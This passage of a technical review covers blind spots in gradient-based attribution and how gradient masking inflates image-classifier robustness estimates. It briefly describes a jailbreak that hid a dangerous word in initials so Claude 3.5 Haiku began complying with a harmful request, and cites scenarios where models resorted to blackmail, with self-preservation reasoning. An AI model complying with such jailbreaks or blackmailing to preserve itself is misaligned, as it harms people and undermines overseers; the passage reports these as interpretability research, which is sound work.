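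aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the gradient of t's pre-activation (or of the output) with respect to aₛ, along paths that don't pass through any other feature.

An attribution graph measures a feature's direct effect as the gradient times the feature's activation, which is zero for a feature that is off. Leaving such features out keeps the graph manageable, since only around a hundred features are active at each token, out of up to 30 million in the largest transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the assumption that only active features matter to the response can fail. An answer may depend on other features suppressing a feature that would otherwise be active.

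### A suppressed feature that would have changed the answer

Suppose a user asks which sport a certain person plays. Feature Q is active for any question, feature A for a famous name, and feature B when the model can't answer. Let M be the logit of the correct sport minus the logit of an apology, so that the model answers if M is positive. The features interact as follows:

B = ReLU(4Q − 6A) and M = 2Q + 0.5A − 2B.

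For a famous name, Q = 1 and A = 1. B has a pre-activation of −2 and is off, so M is 2.5 and the model answers. For an unknown name, A = 0, which makes B = 4 and M = −6, and the model apologizes. The two attribution graphs contain these edges:

| Edge | Famous name | Unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| Q to M | 2 | 2 |
| A to M | 0.5 | absent, because A is off |
| Q to B | absent, because B is off | 4 |
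| A to B | absent, because B is off | absent, because A is off |
| B to M | absent, because B is off | −8 |

In the first graph, A appears to contribute 0.5, but removing A from the model would lower M from 2.5 to −6, a change of 8.5. The missing 8 is A's effect through B, which isn't in the graph. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, an analyst might leave A out of the graph too because its edge is only 0.5.

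The edge from A to B appears in neither graph, because each graph leaves out one of the two features. The more reliably A suppresses B, the less often both are active. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with maps of the connections between features across all prompts. Such maps contain many meaningless connections. Keeping only pairs of features that are often active together could filter these out, but it would also discard the connections through which one feature consistently prevents another from firing.

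Testing the graph against the model may not reveal the omission. Ameisen and colleagues removed features and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.72, but the test covered only pairs of features in the graph, so it couldn't show which inactive features would have switched on after a removal.

### Suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku

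The example is a simplified version of a mechanism that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The team found this by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining features active on at least one of the two prompts.

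Further experiments supported the explanation. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words expressing uncertainty. But turning on features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many of the changes had to be very strong to have an effect.

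In a second case, the researchers did not know which feature should have fired. They studied a prompt that hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words and got the model to begin complying with a harmful request. The graph showed how the model assembled the word letter by letter but not why it didn't refuse straight away. The researchers compared the prompt with a direct version of the request and found two plausible refusal-related features that were active at only about 30% and 10% of their usual strength. When they strongly activated a feature for requests to make the dangerous item, the model could refuse immediately. That feature had been off at that point in the text, so the ordinary graph could not have shown it.

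### Finding the missing features

An analyst who already suspects that B matters can add it to the graph by hand. For the famous name, B then has incoming edges of 4 from Q and −6 from A, which add up to its pre-activation of −2. Without A's edge, the pre-activation would be 4, so A keeps B off. But adding B by hand gives up one of the graphs' main attractions, that they don't require a hypothesis in advance.

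Comparing two prompts requires less guesswork, but the analyst still has to choose a second prompt that switches the right feature on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. The analyst would remove each active feature in turn and record which inactive ones switch on. For a prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features each, that takes 2,000 runs. The search also misses any feature that two others each suppress strongly enough to keep inactive. If a second feature also contributed −6 to B, removing either one would still leave B at −2. Testing every pair would take about two million runs.

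*What is Missing?* (2026) proposes a related method for image classifiers, called non-target attribution. Standard attribution explains a class using images of that class, so it can reveal inhibition only from things present in those images. Non-target attribution also calculates the class's scores on images of other classes. In those images, a dog lead can get a negative score for "wolf", for example. The equivalent for a feature such as B is to trace the inputs to its pre-activation on prompts where it is off.

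*DifFRACT* (2026) also finds suppression in diffusion models, which generate images from noise. Its attribution graphs include features whose negative edges suppress a competing concept. To replace one concept with another, the researchers had to change both the features that were present and those that suppressed the alternative. Graphs like these can show what suppresses a concept only after someone has chosen that concept.

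Most available tools still use only active features. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making attribution graphs, calculates effects only for features with nonzero activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same restriction to models that process both images and text.

### Suppressed or only weakly supported

Most of the features missing from a graph are irrelevant to the prompt, so it would help to know which ones are actively suppressed. A strongly negative pre-activation is one possible sign. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for this sign in latents that switch off when a description becomes more specific. They compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel" and recorded which latents were active at the noun.

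Adding one to five adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. In the language model Gemma 3 270M, Bolik and colleagues examined latents that had been active in earlier layers but were switched off by one adjective. At the noun, about 80% of these latents had pre-activations close to zero, and few had clearly negative ones. They conclude that these latents had mostly lost support rather than been suppressed.

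A near-zero pre-activation doesn't show that an inactive feature received little input, because strong excitation and strong inhibition can also cancel. Distinguishing the two cases requires the individual incoming edges, which standard attribution graphs don't calculate for inactive features.

Dead latents limit the search further. If the transcoder has no live feature for a concept, the concept's contribution ends up in the error nodes, which have no incoming edges, and the analyst can't add the concept to the graph by hand. If another feature suppresses the concept on this prompt, there may be no error to notice either.

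## Discrete steps that block the gradient

A sparse autoencoder's top-k rule gives no gradient to a latent that narrowly misses the cut. Language models contain similar steps: they may round numbers, run a few experts out of many, and pick one token at a time. As *Compression Through Time* (2026) notes for networks that use only the sign of a number, the gradient of such a step is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the output jumps. (Some defences for image classifiers use such steps to block an attacker's gradients.)

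Averaging gradients along a path can capture the effect of a ReLU switching on, but it misses the effect of a jump, because the gradients on either side of a jump don't depend on its size.

### Rounding

Quantized models store or process numbers at low precision to save memory and computation. Suppose a model rounds an activation x to the nearest whole number, and later layers compute M = 10 × round(x). At x = 0.4, the gradient of M is 10 with respect to the rounded value but zero with respect to x, even though moving x to 0.6 raises M by 10.

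Rounding activations while the model runs blocks the gradients that would pass through the rounding step. Gradients still reach everything after that step, and any earlier part that has another route to the output. If only the weights are rounded, and this happens before the model is used, gradients for activations aren't blocked, because the rounded weights are constants.

### Choosing experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the k with the highest scores. It adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores. An unselected expert contributes nothing to the output, so its internal computation gets no gradient.

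In this example, a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher router score. Expert A scores 2.0 and expert B scores 1.9. If A runs, M is 4 times A's softmax weight. If B runs, M is −3 times B's weight. With these scores, A runs with a weight of σ(2.0 − 1.9) = 0.525, so M is 2.10. The gradient of M with respect to B's score is about −1, because raising that score lowers A's weight.

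| B's score | Expert that runs | Gradient estimate of M | True M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | A | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1.99 | A | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2.01 | B | 1.99 | −1.51 |

The gradient describes only A, and would be the same if B's output were a hundred times larger. But raising B's score by just over 0.1 replaces A's computation with B's. Taking gradients at more points wouldn't help, because nearly all of the change is the jump from 2.00 to −1.50 at the boundary. Some models apply the softmax only to the selected experts. If they select only one expert, its weight is always 1, so even the router scores get a gradient of zero.

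Blocked gradients affect training too. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) warns that experts that receive no tokens stop being updated, much like dead units. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested sets of experts that four trained models had not chosen. On the "fragile" tokens that drive hard reasoning, they consistently found sets that gave the correct next token a higher probability than the chosen experts did, with the same amount of computation. They trace this to the training loss, which scores only the experts that run.

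### Errors from later expert switches

Replacing an expert in one layer changes the input to later layers, which may then select different experts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this distorts gradient estimates. They studied Qwen3.6, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma 4, which runs 8 of 128. On 24 multiple-choice questions, they replaced two or three experts at a time and recorded the change in the difference between two answers' logits. They compared these changes with estimates from Zhang and Wang's five-step method.

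| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the true effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average error, later layers choose freely | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Average error, later layers keep their original experts | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Almost all of the error disappeared when the later layers kept their experts. When those layers could switch experts, using 20 steps instead of five barely reduced the error, as one would expect if jumps cause it.

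Fixing the later experts left the average effect at over 90% of its normal size, but on Qwen3.6 the effects with and without switching still differed by 0.058 on average, over half the size of a typical effect. Fixing the experts therefore makes the gradient accurate only for an intervention in which they can't switch.

Xu and colleagues' own method estimates the effect of the switches:

1. Run the model once, recording the router scores and the outputs of all candidate experts, including unselected ones.
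2. Use derivatives to estimate how the replacement changes the scores at the next router.
3. Apply the top-k rule to the new scores, and carry the effect of any switch forward to later routers.
4. Repeat the calculation with the later experts fixed, and add the difference between the two results to a second-order estimate.

On a larger set of 158 questions, this reduced the error of the five-step method by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and 22% to 47% on Gemma 4. It also found 79% of the five most influential combinations of replacements on Qwen3.6, up from 63%. But it currently takes more computation than making the replacements and measuring their exact effects.

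Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar problem with integrated gradients in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. When the router chose experts again at each point on the path, the median gap between the total of the scores and the change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the experts fixed to those chosen for the actual input, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

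The scores' ranking of tokens still beat a random order for 91% of outputs when Nguyen removed the top-ranked tokens, and for 78% when Nguyen restored them. The size of the gap was a poor predictor of how well a ranking did. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) also reports fairly good rankings, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.78 between gradient-based scores and measured effects in two ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Gradients therefore seem adequate for a rough ranking in these models, but they can miss a component that matters mainly because it triggers a switch. Neither Nguyen nor Xu and colleagues measured how a switch changes the rest of a generated answer.

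### Choosing tokens and calling tools

A language model adds each token it picks to its input for the next step. The gradient of a later token's probability covers all the earlier text, including text the model wrote, but is computed with that text held fixed. It therefore can't show how a different prompt would have led the model to write something else.

Suppose a model writes either "check" or "guess" before it answers. It is right 90% of the time after "check" and 30% of the time after "guess", and the prompt affects only this choice. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of "check" from 20% to 80%, accuracy rises from 42% to 78%. But once the model has written "guess", the probability of a right answer is 30% whatever the prompt, so the gradient of that probability with respect to the prompt is zero.

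Calling a tool also blocks the gradient. The model writes a query, an outside program such as a search engine runs it, and the result comes back as text. Gradients from the answer reach the returned text but can't pass back through the program to the query.

### Three substitutes for the missing gradient

Let z be a random choice that equals 1 with probability θ = 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and let the result be h(z) = (z − 0.4)². Then h(1) = 0.36 and h(0) = 0.16, so the average result is

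0.36θ + 0.16(1 − θ).

Its true gradient with respect to θ is 0.2. Backpropagation through a single sample gives zero, because a small change in θ almost never changes the sampled z.

**The straight-through estimator** makes the discrete choice in the forward pass but treats it as the identity function, with a slope of 1, in the backward pass. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) traces the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lectures. In the example, the estimate is h′(z), which is 1.2 if z = 1 and −0.8 if z = 0. The average is −0.6, which has the wrong sign because the estimator uses the slopes of h at 0 and 1, while the true gradient depends on the difference between h(1) and h(0).

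For rounding, the straight-through estimator computes the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. With M = 10 × round(x), it predicts that moving x from 0.4 to 0.6 raises M by 2, but M actually rises by 10. It predicts that moving x from 0.4 to 0.45 raises M by 0.5, but M doesn't change. According to *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), the error is small if the rounding changes the value little and the rest of the network is smooth. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that a properly chosen version gives, on average, a direction that lowers the training loss. This helps explain why the estimator works for training, but it doesn't show that the estimate for any one activation is accurate.

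The same trick can give unselected experts a gradient. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes a training method, DenseMixer, that uses the outputs of all experts in the backward pass. In the two-expert example, this changes the gradient for B's score from −1.00 to −1.75. The new gradient reflects B's output, but it still predicts a change of only −0.19 when B's score rises to 2.01, while the true change is −3.61.

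**Gumbel-softmax** replaces the random choice with a weighted blend of the options. Adding Gumbel noise to each option's log probability and picking the option with the highest total gives an exact random draw. Gumbel-softmax instead divides the totals by a temperature and applies a softmax, which might give two options weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Gradients can pass through this blend. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for the blended problem but biased for the original one.

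At a temperature of 1, the average estimate in the example is −0.24, which again has the wrong sign. At 0.1 it is 0.12, which has the right sign, but most single estimates are near zero and a few are as low as −7 or as high as 15. Long chains of choices can make the bias worse. In simulations for *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), estimates at a temperature of 1 varied little but moved further from the true gradient as the number of time steps grew.

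**Score-function estimates** don't need a gradient of the result at all. The analyst samples a choice, observes the result, and multiplies it by the gradient of the log probability of that choice:

h(z) × d log p(z)/dθ.

This estimate is 0.36/0.1 = 3.6 if z = 1, and −0.16/0.9 = −0.18 if z = 0. The average is exactly 0.2, so the estimate is unbiased, but 90% of single samples have the wrong sign. With ten samples, there is a 35% chance that z is never 1, in which case their average also has the wrong sign.

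Subtracting the true average result, 0.18, from h(z) changes the two estimates to 1.8 and 0.02, both with the right sign. In practice, people estimate that average from samples. If all ten samples are 0, subtracting the sample average gives an estimate of exactly zero, so the analyst misses the effect of the option that was never sampled.

| Method | Average estimate (true value 0.2) | Main weakness |
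|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −0.6 | Bias |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | −0.24 | Bias |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.12 | Some bias, high variance |
| Score function | 0.2 | High variance |

Of the three estimators, only the score-function estimator works when the choice is passed to an ordinary search engine or other outside program. The straight-through estimator and Gumbel-softmax need the gradient of whatever follows the choice, and such a program doesn't provide one.

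### Attribution with the response held fixed

Most attribution methods for generated text avoid the break in the gradient by keeping the response fixed. They measure how the prompt affects the log probability of that response, which is a smooth function of the prompt's embeddings. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with some of the prompt's tokens masked. Like DeepLIFT, it then uses ratios instead of slopes to divide the change in log probability among the masked tokens.

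In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared fixed responses under prompts with and without a suggested answer. They trained a small module to edit the model's activations so that one prompt produced the other's token probabilities, then scored each edit with integrated gradients. Within a response, the median correlation between these scores and the effects of removing the edits was 0.58 in a Gemma model and 0.68 in a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when using only the size of the edit. Half of the ten edits they tested per response were the highest-scoring ones, so the test provides little evidence about important edits with low scores.

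When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an attribution method can assign most of the credit to the model's own text. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of key prompt tokens that an attribution method ranked in its top 10%. It was 26% when the model answered directly and 9% when it reasoned first, even though the ranking excluded the model's own text. They therefore trace credit from the answer to the reasoning, and then from the reasoning to the prompt.

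Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this by multiplying scores along each path through the text. If an answer gets 0.8 of its credit from a reasoning sentence, which gets 0.5 of its credit from a sentence in the prompt, that path contributes 0.4. This improved every result they report from tests that remove prompt sentences and measure the probability of the original output. But the method sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence gets no credit for making a step less likely. The tests also don't show what the model would have written without the removed sentences.

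### Resampling the reasoning

Finding out what else the model would have written requires running it again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 responses to hard maths problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They compared the final answers, using only replacements that differed in meaning from the original.

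Sentences that stated plans or expressed uncertainty had larger effects than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations seemed to matter most. A plan may make a later calculation almost inevitable, but forcing an answer straight after the plan misses this effect.

They also tried keeping the text fixed and blocking attention to one sentence at a time. The effects on later sentences correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Random variation between samples probably explains some of the disagreement, but blocking attention also leaves out the effects that a sentence has by changing which sentences come next.

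Macar, Bogdan and colleagues showed in *Thought Branches* (2025) that these effects can carry a prompt's influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each response into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden rise at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices in the text, and attribution that holds the text fixed does not measure that influence.

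Models also often restate an idea after someone removes it, which can make an important step look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the response. In scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation still had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan affected it more.

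Resampling takes far more computation than a gradient. The average response in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence would take over 14,000 continuations. Even then, 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing a continuation that the model writes 1% of the time.

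## Adversarial search when gradients are masked

To test how robust an image classifier is, researchers search for small changes to an image that make the classifier give a wrong answer. Most of these searches follow a gradient. In some classifiers, the gradients don't lead to these failures, a problem called gradient masking. The search then finds few of the failures, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

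### How a robustness test works

The tester first decides which changes to allow. A common rule for small colour photographs lets each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. If the classifier mislabels an image changed within the allowed limit, that image is an adversarial example.

The most popular search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which tries to increase the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the procedure. For a limit on each pixel, a step is

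x_new = P(x + η × sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sign keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero, and η is the step size. P moves any pixel that has gone too far back to the nearest allowed value. The search starts at the original image or a random allowed image near it.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier gets right even under attack. A search can miss adversarial examples, but every one it finds is real, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and 60 of those have an adversarial example, so its true robust accuracy is 30%. If PGD finds examples for only 25 of the 60, the measured figure is 65%. If a second attack succeeds on 40 of the 60, including 15 that PGD also succeeded on, the two attacks together succeed on 50, and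 the bound falls to 40%.

PGD finds the failures that the gradient leads to, not a random sample of them, so we can't assume that the 35 it missed resemble the 25 it found.

### When confidence removes the gradient

At the logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the predicted probabilities minus the truth. The gradient for the pixels is therefore

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where z_y and p_y are the logit and probability of the correct class, and the sum covers the other classes. As p_y approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero. PGD can cope with a tiny gradient because it uses only the signs. It fails when rounding makes the gradient exactly zero or changes its direction.

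Suppose a classifier has two classes and one input x, which starts at 0 and may change by up to 0.05. The correct class's logit exceeds the other by 3 − 100x, so the classifier is wrong whenever x is above 0.03. At x = 0, the wrong class has a probability of 0.047 and the loss has a gradient of 4.7, so PGD increases x and finds a failure.

Multiplying both logits by 50 changes the lead to 150 − 5,000x, which still changes sign at x = 0.03, so every decision stays the same. The wrong class's probability at x = 0 is now about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic (about 10⁻⁴⁵). The computed gradient is therefore zero, so PGD stays at x = 0 and the classifier looks robust.

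A smaller lead can distort the gradient without removing it. Once the lead exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to 1, which removes the first term of the formula, but the small p_i can still be represented, so the other terms remain. The search then follows a gradient that raises the wrong logits without accounting for the correct one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify rounding and underflow (numbers too small to represent) as key reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

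Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. They then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which left the classifier's decisions unchanged but gave PGD a usable gradient and made its estimate of robustness much more accurate.

### Defensive distillation

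The best-known case of this error began with a defence called defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities.
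3. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

For fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the return to T = 1, though they said the idea needed further formal analysis. Raising T from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of their attack on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%.

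Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a different explanation. Training at temperature T makes a network learn logits about T times larger, which compensates for the division by T. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one with T = 100. Setting T back to 1 therefore has much the same effect as multiplying the logits by 50 in the example above.

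When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again and made two other small changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of images, up from 0.45%. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

Not every attack failed because of vanishing gradients. One version of the earlier attack used the logits directly, so the softmax couldn't flatten its gradient. It failed because it gave the same weight to changes in every logit, even those of classes the network was very unlikely to predict. A one-step attack also kept failing after the logits were back to a normal size, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

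Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used a loss based on the logits and found an adversarial example every time. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the average size of the change needed to produce an adversarial example was −0.05. Raising the temperature had stopped particular attacks without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

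### Losses that keep the signal

A simple logit-based loss is the margin, max z_i − z_y, where the maximum is over the wrong classes. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is ∇z_i − ∇z_y, where i is the wrong class with the largest logit, and it has no probability factors to shrink it. In the example with enlarged logits, this gradient is 5,000, and PGD moves in the right direction.

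The margin still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant or adding the same number to each doesn't change the resulting difference of logits ratio (DLR).

Yu and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss but first rescale the logits so that the top two differ by a chosen amount. The table compares these losses for an image whose correct class has the highest logit.

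| | Logits 9, 6 and 4 | Logits 450, 300 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second class | 0.047 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| Margin | −3 | −150 |
| DLR | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Probability of the second class after rescaling to a gap of 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

An earlier version of the rescaling method set the gap to 1. Yu and colleagues instead derive its value from a worst-case bound on rounding errors, and report stronger attacks with it on three image datasets. Their bound treats the rounding error as a fixed amount, which suits a subtraction such as 1 − p_y but overstates the error in a small number that the computer stores directly.

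The choice of loss makes a noticeable difference even for classifiers that nobody suspects of masking gradients. Using the same version of PGD on 43 classifiers, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin loss and 50.5% with DLR. The two logit-based losses have similar averages, but on individual classifiers the margin loss gave a robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR.

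Changing the loss function fixes the gradient only at the output. If a rounding step or a layer of inactive units blocks the gradient between the logits and the pixels, the attack still gets no signal.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They distinguish three types and describe a way around each.

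| Type | Typical cause | How they recovered a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Steps that have no usable derivative, or numerical errors | Used a surrogate gradient in the backward pass |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the image or network at test time | Averaged the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | Repeated calculations that act like a very deep network | Searched over different variables, chosen so that the gradient stays usable |

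Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks fully circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, within the limits that each defence's creators had set. Under attack, four of the seven had 0% accuracy when tested without any extra protection their creators had combined them with.

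The two remaining defences used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. One kept an accuracy of 47% and the other 15%.

Such results led Croce and Hein to build AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. The third searches for the smallest input change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two classifiers, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

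### Masking that nobody intended

Training can mask a network's gradients even when nothing in its design blocks them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a network trained on adversarial examples made in a single gradient step, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on ordinary images, 88.5% on images from the same one-step attack, and 0% against PGD, which takes many steps.

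Gomes plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient's direction. The loss rose sharply near the image and then fell quickly, so a single long step ended where the loss was low again. Training had made the one-step attack ineffective without making the networks robust.

Privacy protection can also mask gradients. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's gradient and adds noise, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two small network designs on handwritten digits. For one design trained with a high cap and a lot of noise, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, which could be mistaken for robustness. A gradient-free attack succeeded on 98% of images for one of these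 private networks, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

The private networks had more zero gradients, and many of their nonzero gradients were unusually large. PGD's success rate didn't level off for the second design, so private training doesn't always have this effect.

Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1, is another common ingredient. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) combined it with one-step adversarial training and a large random initial perturbation. Increasing only the smoothing raised the network's accuracy against PGD from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much weaker with ten-step training.

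Naseer and colleagues' experiment is more convincing than their explanation, which is that label smoothing always weakens gradients during training. Smoothing can also strengthen them. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, lowering the target from 1 to 0.9 changes the gradient for that logit from −0.001 to 0.099, which is about a hundred times larger in magnitude.

In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) tried to make networks robust with a penalty based on the first and second derivatives of the loss. They saw masking in early experiments, where the networks became almost 100% confident and the penalty stopped working, so they changed the method to avoid it. Against PGD with cross-entropy, their final network kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for the best other method they trained on the same small architecture. Against the DLR attack, their network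 kept only 18%, compared with 39% for standard adversarial training.

Ma and colleagues suggest partial masking as one possible cause, along with overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and errors in their approximation. They argue that masking can't explain all of the network's apparent robustness, because its accuracy was still 36% under the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. That figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and the DLR attack gives a tighter bound of 18%.

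Giving some training images more weight than others can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a method that weights images by how close they are to a class boundary. Networks trained this way looked robust to ordinary PGD until rescaling the logits gave the attack a stronger gradient.

### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking, and Boenisch and colleagues add others. Most of these signs involve comparing two attacks, one of which should in theory do better.

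| Check | Warning sign | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | The one-step attack does better | Both may follow the same misleading gradient |
| Compare with a gradient-free attack | The gradient-free attack does better | The gradient-free attack may be weak too |
| Remove the limit on changes | Some images still resist | Attacks within the limit may still fail |
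| Sample allowed images at random | Sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed | Failures may be too rare to find by chance |
| Raise the limit or the number of steps | Success stops rising below 100% | The attack may improve and still miss many failures |
| Transfer adversarial examples from a similar network | They do better than a direct attack | The two networks may have different weaknesses |

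The third check works because an attacker with no limit on how much it can change an image can turn every image into the same plain grey square, and no classifier can then tell the images apart. In practice the check catches little, since nearly all the masked networks that Gomes tested fell to 0% accuracy under an unlimited attack and so passed.

Gomes's figures for Feature Scatter, a published defence that also uses label smoothing, show how much a comparison of attacks can miss. Its accuracy was 71.5% against a one-step attack, 67.5% against PGD and 67.0% against a gradient-free attack. Those results gave almost no warning that AutoAttack would reduce its accuracy to 39%. One clue was that doubling PGD's limit lowered the accuracy by only 6 points, compared with over 21 for a network trained on PGD examples.

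A defence can pass all five of the original checks and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations. In one of their tests on photographs, the noise raised accuracy against PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

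Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of warning signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues object to papers that treat the list as sufficient. They recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients, though they say even these may not catch everything. A warning sign is good evidence that a test is unreliable, but a test that shows none may still have missed many failures.

### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

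"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence from 2024, shows how robust a network with masked gradients can appear. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and classifies the result from several layers of a network. CrossMax then combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, does the same for each class, and keeps the third-highest result for each class.

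The creators reported high accuracy against AutoAttack. They also found that starting from a blank image and following the gradient towards "cat" produced an image with cat-like features. Earlier robust networks had the same property, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found two warning signs using existing tests. When they plotted the loss for small changes to an image, the surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the randomness. They also ran a unit test, which retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of images. Unlike a comparison between two attacks, this test has a known right answer, so every miss is a failure of the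 attack.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
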